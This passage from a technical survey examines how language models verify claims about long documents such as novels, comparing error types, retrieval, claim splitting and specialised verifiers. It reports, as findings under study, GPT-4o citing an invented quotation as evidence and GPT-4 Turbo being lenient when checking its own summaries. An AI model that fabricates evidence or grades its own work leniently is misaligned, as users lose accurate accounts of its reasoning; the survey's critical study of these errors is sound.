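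*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) also lists overcaution among the main errors of a small verifier trained to reason. It defines overcaution to include rejecting a claim when most of the claim's parts are supported. Some of those rejections would be correct under the rule that one unsupported part makes a claim false.

**A missed false detail.** Claude 3 Opus accepted a false claim that none of the writers on a train went on an excursion because they all had to attend a festival event. Juliet, who went on the excursion, is also a writer. The model's explanation looks well supported because it quotes a real passage, about chairs set out for the festival audience, that fits most of the claim. Checking each part of the claim separately would at least have raised the question of who counts as a writer. The small verifier made a related error when it accepted a claim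 because the claim shared many words with the document.

The frequency in the table comes from the label review by Seo and colleagues. The review covered short documents and only claims where a model had disagreed with the label, so the frequency may differ for books.

**Lies and asides.** GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim that the narrator of a mystery gives no early hint of how the first victim dies, but its evidence was a bloodied handprint and a dripping murder weapon in the prologue. The narrator, himself a mystery writer, is only describing what such prologues usually contain, and the victim dies of poison. GPT-4o also reached the right verdict on a claim about the thriller *Safe and Sound*, but it cited as fact a lie told by a character called Tyson.

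Models also make the opposite error. Ahuja and colleagues found that they sometimes reported a contradiction when a character was only bluffing or pretending to be nice. People also find it hard to decide when to believe a character, so Yu and colleagues told their annotators to accept what characters say unless the book later reveals a deception. A prompt could include the same rule, but the model would still have to find the later revelation.

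**Overturned passages.** Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim about the father of Emily Sparrow's child because it relied on chapters that leave the question open and missed the later confession. But a later passage doesn't always settle a claim. GPT-4o rejected a true claim about another novel, that Wyatt apologises to Ernest because he believes McTavish left him a bad review, partly because the book later reveals that someone else was behind the review. The claim is about what Wyatt believed, which could be mistaken. Verifying claims about beliefs, promises and plans therefore requires checking when those beliefs, promises or plans held, as well as what turned out to be true.

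**Invented quotations.** In its reply about *Safe and Sound*, GPT-4o also quoted a sentence in which Tyson clamps his hands around Grace's neck. The sentence isn't in the book, and he never chokes her. The reply joined it to a genuine line in which Tyson says he disposed of a body for her, which proves the claim false. Searching the book for the whole quotation would have found nothing, so finding the real evidence would have required searching for the second half separately.

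Quotation marks appeared in 49.6 percent of Claude 3 Opus's replies and 18.6 percent of GPT-4o's. Karpinska and colleagues found every Claude 3 Opus quotation they checked in the books, but they don't report how many they checked. Replies with quotations were no more likely to have the right verdict than replies without them.

**The wrong detail.** A model can correctly answer False while objecting to a part of the claim that is accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's objection to Owen's detective work is typical. This error is especially hard to detect in False verdicts, because a claim may have several parts and the answer is the same whichever one the model objects to. A True verdict on the matching true claim is some reassurance, since a model with the same mistaken objection would probably have rejected that claim too.

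**Outside knowledge.** Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from another benchmark, which uses novels with the main names swapped. The model recognised the original novels and identified the changes. A model that can do this could judge a claim by the original instead of the text in the prompt, although the researchers didn't test whether GPT-4 Turbo does. A human annotator for NoCha made this kind of error, mislabelling a claim about *The Great Gatsby* after confusing the book with the film.

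Machine-written tests often include questions that a model can answer without the document. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions on professional documents, started from 3,550 machine-written candidates and filtered out any that a model could answer from world knowledge, metadata or the question's wording alone. This was the most common reason for rejection. Answers given without using the document are usually right, so the problem goes unnoticed until a document differs from common knowledge. A user can test for it by changing a well-known date or name in a copy of the document and asking about the changed version.

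### Errors on claims from book summaries

Kim and colleagues counted the wrong verdicts that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo gave on 723 claims from summaries of seven books, which AI models had written in ordinary use. Both models received the full text of the books. Readers had judged 654 of the claims faithful to the book and 69 unfaithful.

| Checker | Unfaithful claims caught | Faithful claims wrongly rejected | Rejections that were right | Accuracy |
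|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 41 of 69 | 31 of 654 | 57% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 of 69 | 48 of 654 | 37% | 87.7% |
| Accepting every claim | 0 of 69 | 0 of 654 | – | 90.5% |

Claude 3 Opus was barely more accurate than a program that accepts everything, and GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate. Both also did badly at catching errors. Claude 3 Opus missed 28 of the 69 errors, and 31 of its 72 warnings were false alarms.

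GPT-4 Turbo was unusually lenient when checking claims from its own summaries. It accepted 121 of 124 (98 percent), including 14 of the 17 unfaithful ones, compared with 88 percent of the claims from other models' summaries. This result covers one older model and seven books, but it is plausible, because a model that misreads a passage when writing a summary may well misread it the same way when checking the summary. Using a different model as the checker is a simple precaution.

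The researchers also sorted Claude 3 Opus's errors by type. Of these errors, 23.1 percent involved claims about something other than the story's events, such as how the book is told. Another 20.5 percent involved claims that needed common-sense judgement, and 12.8 percent involved confusion between characters. The percentages fit a sample of 39 errors, so only five would involve confusion between characters.

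Of the 28 unfaithful claims that Claude 3 Opus accepted, 21 (75 percent) required indirect reasoning to refute. About 18 would be expected, since 62.8 percent of all the unfaithful claims about these books required it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with such reasoning, but a difference of about three claims is weak evidence that it caused the errors.

### Checking the grounds

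A program can reject a verdict that the model's own evidence doesn't support. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system in which a model labels each passage as supporting or refuting the claim and states its confidence. The system accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if at least one passage has the matching label with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. A "supported" verdict also requires the model to report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts. When a claim contains a phrase such as "said" or "according to", the system uses a second request to check who made the statement and when. It changes verdicts that fail these checks to "not enough information".

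These rules should catch unsupported verdicts and some confusion over who said what. They are less likely to catch a confident misreading, because the same model reaches the verdict and labels the passages. For example, a model that mistakes a character's lie for a fact can label the lie as strong support.

Cited locations also need checking. When Pham and colleagues had a model write claims directly from the full text of books, 28.9 percent of the claims were valid but came with an explanation that cited the wrong chapters. The rate was 4.6 percent for claims written from chapter outlines. Long lists of pages don't help much either. For the questions kept in *XL-DocBench*, the automatic pipeline proposed an average of 9.13 evidence pages per question, while human experts marked 2.30.

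Strictly requiring quotations would reject some sound verdicts. The readers hired by Kim and colleagues had finished the books and could search the text, yet they supplied evidence for every part of their reasoning only 51.6 percent of the time. For 107 of the 3,158 claims, they couldn't cite anything. Some claims are about a theme that runs through the whole book, and others are false because something never happens, which no single passage can show.

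A more practical requirement for False verdicts on compound claims is that the model name the false detail and give the correct one from the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then have had to describe what Owen does instead of helping with the mystery, and a reader could have checked that description against the book.

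## Whole document, retrieved passages or split claims

Many wrong verdicts start when the model overlooks a passage or skips a detail. A program can search the book first and send the model only the passages that look relevant (retrieval), or it can split the claim into simple statements for the model to judge one by one. Developers can also train a model for the task, whether it receives the whole book and claim or these smaller pieces.

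### Retrieval on NoCha

Karpinska and colleagues cut each book into excerpts of about 285 words and scored them with BM25, a standard formula that ranks excerpts higher when they share words with the claim, especially rare words. GPT-4o received the top 5, 25 or 50 excerpts, ordered by rank rather than by their position in the book. On average, 50 excerpts made up 17 percent of a book.

The table shows the outcome for each pair of claims. The last three columns follow by subtraction from the published counts.

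| Input to GPT-4o | Both right | Both called True | Both called False | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.2% | 5.5% | 61.8% | 4.5% |
| 25 excerpts | 44.1% | 13.5% | 37.7% | 4.8% |
| 50 excerpts | 49.7% | 16.1% | 30.0% | 4.3% |
| Whole book | 55.8% | 21.7% | 20.1% | 2.4% |

With five excerpts, GPT-4o got 90.0 percent of the false claims right but only 33.7 percent of the true ones, because a True verdict needs a passage to support every detail. For the claim about the father of Emily Sparrow's child, a keyword search will favour scenes that mention Emily, the pregnancy or the year, but those scenes don't establish who the father is. John's later confession does, but it may share almost no words with the claim, so the model would not see it.

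The whole-book row covers only the 617 pairs about books that fit in GPT-4o's context window. On the pairs that all the closed models labelled, GPT-4o still scored higher with the whole book (58.2 percent) than with 50 excerpts (51.0 percent). But with 50 excerpts it did slightly better than any other model with whole books.

Retrieval helped most when the evidence was in one place:

| Evidence scope | 5 excerpts | 25 excerpts | 50 excerpts | Whole book, six closed models |
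|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences (15 pairs) | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| A longer passage (48 pairs) | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% | 47.6% |
| The whole book (58 pairs) | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% | 41.6% |

Karpinska and colleagues attribute the low scores in the bottom row to the jumbled order of the excerpts. The scores in the last column are just as low, so order can't be the whole explanation. That column pools GPT-4o with weaker models, and GPT-4o alone probably did better with the whole book.

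### Better and worse search

Newer systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns the claim and each passage into lists of numbers, and the program picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's. Li and colleagues gave their embedding model a summary of the whole book along with the query. On questions about English detective stories, the ten passages it retrieved contained 70 percent of the relevant evidence, compared with 49 percent for an ordinary embedding model.

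On NoCha's public sample, the better search with ten passages raised Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy from 41 to 49 percent of pairs, a gain of five pairs out of 63. Given only the summary, the model got 32 percent of pairs right, though it may have remembered some of these classic novels.

Bad search results can be worse than none. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims. The model labelled 81 percent correctly from the claim alone, 38 percent with evidence from a keyword search, and 87 percent with the benchmark's own evidence. The paper concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck. The high score without evidence must come largely from memory. The poor evidence probably led the model to answer that it lacked enough information, which would be reasonable given what it received but counted as an error. A model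 has no memory of a private contract, so it must rely on what the search finds.

### Encoders that read the full document

Having a large language model read every document in full is slow and expensive, so some companies use encoders, smaller models that label text instead of writing it. Most of these encoders accept about 8,000 tokens, and the software cuts off the rest. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, extended one to 32,000 tokens. During training, they took words that appeared in both halves of a long text and hid them in the second half, so the encoder had to look far back to recover them. They then trained it to mark each token of an AI-written answer as supported by the document or not.

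The test used 337 answers about documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model had planted invented details in half of the answers. The long encoder found 55 percent of the unsupported content. The software had to truncate 95 percent of the inputs to fit an 8,000-token encoder, which found 6 percent. The long encoder's F1 was 0.50, which, given its recall, implies that slightly more than half of what it flagged was actually supported.

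The short encoder and GPT-4o given five excerpts both lacked most of the evidence, but the encoder accepted nearly every claim, while GPT-4o rejected most of them. Language models also differ from one another in the verdict they default to when evidence is missing.

The experiment compares full reading only with truncation, so it can't show whether full reading beats a good search. A separate test suggests that the encoder's usable range is shorter than its window. It reliably connected a hidden word to its earlier mention up to about 2,000 tokens away but struggled beyond 4,000. Even the full window would hold only a quarter of an average NoCha book. On short documents, the encoder did slightly worse than the older one, with an F1 of 77.0 against 79.2 for whole answers. Its main advantage is speed, as it processes about 16 documents of 24,000 tokens each per second.

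### How claim splitting works

VeriScore, the factuality measure by Song and colleagues, splits a text into claims before judging it. A model processes the text one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after as context so that it can replace "he" with a name. From each sentence it extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the necessary details of time and place. It skips advice, opinions and fiction.

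An earlier method, SAFE, extracted everything, including the statement "3.2 is a number". It also turned one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, so one fact counted several times in the score. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims in 334 of 360 comparisons.

VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, retrieves up to ten results, and has a model judge whether they support every part of the claim. For a claim about a book, the program would search the book instead.

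If the user wants one verdict on a compound claim, the program has to combine the verdicts on the claim's parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes two rules for this. One accepts the claim only if every part is supported. The other takes the harmonic mean of the parts' scores, which gives extra weight to low scores, and accepts the claim if the mean is above 0.5. If four parts score 0.95 and the fifth 0.20, the harmonic mean is 0.54, so the second rule accepts a claim with a part that is probably false. Only the first rule matches the instruction that one false part makes the whole claim false.

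### How errors combine

The strict rule has a cost of its own. Let a be the chance that the model accepts a true part and s the chance that it rejects a false one. If errors are independent, a claim with n parts gets the right verdict with probability

a^n, if every part is true,

1 − (1 − s) × a^(n − 1), if exactly one part is false.

If a claim is split into five parts and the model judges each with 95 percent accuracy, it accepts a true claim 77 percent of the time (0.95^5). It rejects a claim with one false part 96 percent of the time, because an error on any of the four true parts also leads to a rejection.

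| Parts | True claim accepted (a = s = 0.95) | One false part, rejected | True claim accepted (a = 0.99, s = 0.80) | One false part, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 99% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 98% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 96% | 95% | 81% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

A model with no bias on single parts is therefore biased towards False on compound claims. Accepting 95 percent of true five-part claims requires 99 percent accuracy on true parts, which usually means using a more lenient threshold and missing more errors. In the first case, accuracy on five-part claims averages 87 percent if half of them are true, so a model that already judges 87 percent of such claims correctly as a whole would gain nothing from the extra work of splitting.

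As with missed facts, real errors tend to occur together, so the loss is smaller than the table suggests.

Another way to limit false rejections is to count a contradiction only if two models agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) test this in *GauntletScore*, which describes their company's system. The system splits claims and checks each part with up to three models. They compared it with the strictest of the three models alone on 2,992 claims about short documents. The system accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

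### Matching evidence to each part

Studies disagree on whether splitting claims helps. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that it depends on whether each part comes with its own evidence. They split 399 compound claims from Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts, then had people label each part and mark the sentences in news articles that settled it. Qwen3 14B then judged the original claims under several conditions.

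| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 56.4 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 59.6 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 43.4 |

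The last two rows come from a smaller test set, so only large differences from the other rows mean much. The 16-point gap between those two is large enough to support the argument about matched evidence. But people selected that evidence by hand, and a program would have to search for it, which brings back the problem of missing passages. On a larger fact-checking dataset without matched evidence, splitting claims lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8, and on a set of claims about COVID-19 it made no clear difference.

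The score of 62.7 is surprisingly low given that the prompt already contained the correct verdict on every part. Either the model combined the verdicts badly, or the label of a whole rumour often doesn't follow from the labels of its parts.

Akhter and colleagues also conclude that leaving a part undecided does less harm than labelling it wrongly. In their comparison, a small network left 35 percent of the parts undecided, while Qwen left 16 percent. The network was 11 points worse than Qwen at labelling parts, but the final verdicts based on its labels were only about 1 point worse. The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak because the network's results varied by 12 points between runs.

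Splitting should help most with claims that contain many statements, and Hobbs and Hinson's results fit this. Their system's largest gain was on multi-sentence summaries checked against news articles, where it scored 76.5 percent and the better of its two fast models scored 67.1 percent alone. On short claims from Wikipedia, the system scored 3.9 points lower than that model. The system also combines several models, so splitting may not explain the whole gain.

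### What splitting loses

A claim can be false even though all its parts are true. A study by Pham and colleagues includes the false claim that Jean Briggerland's meeting with two ex-convicts precedes a failed attempt on Lydia's life. In the novel, the attempt comes first. If a program splits the claim into the meeting and the attempt, both parts are true and the error goes undetected. Splitting can just as easily remove a causal link, such as the one in the claim that Chuck Norris's title "solidified" his reputation.

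Splitting can also remove what a reader would infer from the original wording. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed. It found no criterion in the literature that guarantees the parts are true exactly when the whole is. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that splitting too finely strips context and adds noise. Its remedy is to use the parts to find evidence but score that evidence against the full claim.

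The damage from splitting claims can be small in simpler texts, such as veterinary advice, which probably depends less on the order of events than a crime novel does. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 splits. Eleven had a problem, such as a slightly changed meaning or an unresolved pronoun, but correcting them barely changed the scores.

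A simple precaution is to write the link between the parts as a separate claim ("the attempt on Lydia's life came before the meeting") and have the model judge the original claim as well. Each extra claim about a book requires sending the book again, unless the provider stores the processed text or the program sends only passages.

### Training on claims written from outlines

In CLIPPER, the training method by Pham and colleagues, Claude outlined each chapter by listing its characters and five to seven major events. The outlines averaged 8,745 tokens per book, about a tenth of the book's length. Claude then used two or three of the listed events to write a true claim and a false one, each with reasoning that cites the chapters. Half of the training claims draw on a single chapter and half on two or more.

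Removing duplicates cut 59.4 percent of the claims, and a GPT-4o check against the outlines cut another 2.4 percent. About 19,000 claims remained, and 16,000 of them were used for training. None of the test books appeared in training. The table gives pair accuracy, and the starting scores for ProLong come from a related version of that model.

| Model and training text | Own test, before | Own test, after | NoCha, before | NoCha, after |
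|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, books | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, books | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
| ProLong 8B, books | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |
| ProLong 8B, short stories | 34.5% | 63.0% | 16.9% | 24.1% |

On NoCha, the three models trained on books ended up only 7 points above the 25 percent expected from coin flips. Llama started well below 25 percent, so it either favoured one verdict or often gave no valid one. Training on equal numbers of true and false claims could have corrected this and raised its score to about 25 percent without improving its reading. Only the remaining 7 points are clear evidence that it had learned to use the books.

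Part of the gap between the two tests comes from small details that outlines omit. Books average 23 chapters, so an outline contains only about 115 to 160 major events. NoCha's books are also longer, up to 336,000 tokens, while Pham and colleagues excluded books above 128,000 tokens.

A third possibility is that the trained models learned the style of the synthetic claims. The same models wrote both the training and the test claims from the same kind of outline, and their false details may share features that false details written by a reader would not. Running the trained models on the test claims without the books would test this, since any score well above 25 percent must come from the wording or from memory.

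Small models seem to learn to find events more easily than to connect them. ProLong did better on both single-chapter and multi-chapter test claims when trained only on single-chapter claims than when trained only on multi-chapter ones. In the false claims that the trained Qwen model still marked as true, the changed detail was most often an event (43 percent) or a person (32 percent).

The synthetic claims are still useful as training data. When Li and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model without them, its average on NoCha's public sample fell from 52.9 to 44.4 percent.

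### Specialised verifiers

Most specialised verifiers work on short documents. Some, such as *ThinknCheck*, write a brief rationale before giving a verdict. In 2026 several companies released decision models, which return only a choice from a fixed list with a probability.

These models now lead the public ranking for LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets of claims with source documents. In November 2026 the best of them, nimble-v4-max, had a balanced accuracy of 79.5 percent, and a version with a third as many parameters scored 77.8 percent. Hobbs and Hinson's system of three models also scored 79.5 percent. On their sample of 2,992 claims, the system scored 80.0 percent and a general frontier model on its own scored 79.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

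The main difference between specialised and general models is cost. Do Rosario and Atef calculated that the decision model Jev costs about 5 cents per thousand claims, 187 times less than GPT-6 Astra, for about the same balanced accuracy. The two models disagreed on 15.2 percent of the claims. Jev was right on 41 of these and GPT-6 Astra on 34, but Jev accepted many more unsupported claims. The two fast decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's system also err towards accepting claims. Each accepts about 89 percent of supported claims but rejects only 67 percent of unsupported ones.

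The comparison may understate what general models can do. At the low effort setting, GPT-6 Astra used no reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. The higher setting added only 0.3 points, but it was tested with a prompt that told the model not to include reasoning in its reply. Both papers also come from companies that sell claim checking.

Seo and colleagues report separate scores that show MiniCheck 7B's weakness on multi-fact claims. It scored 82.0 on the LLM-AggreFact claims, close to o1's 85.4, but on CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats, it scored 59.3 to o1's 75.1. The synthetic multi-fact training claims also helped most on CoverBench, where they raised another small model's score from 58.5 to 66.0. Those claims came from chains of linked Wikipedia articles. A model took a fact from one article, wrote a question about it and answered the question from the next article.

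None of these comparisons used whole books. Jev's requests averaged 1,139 tokens, less than 1 percent of the length of an average NoCha book. A program would first have to select passages from a novel before such a verifier could check a claim about it, and Jev's low price would not make up for a relevant passage that the program missed.
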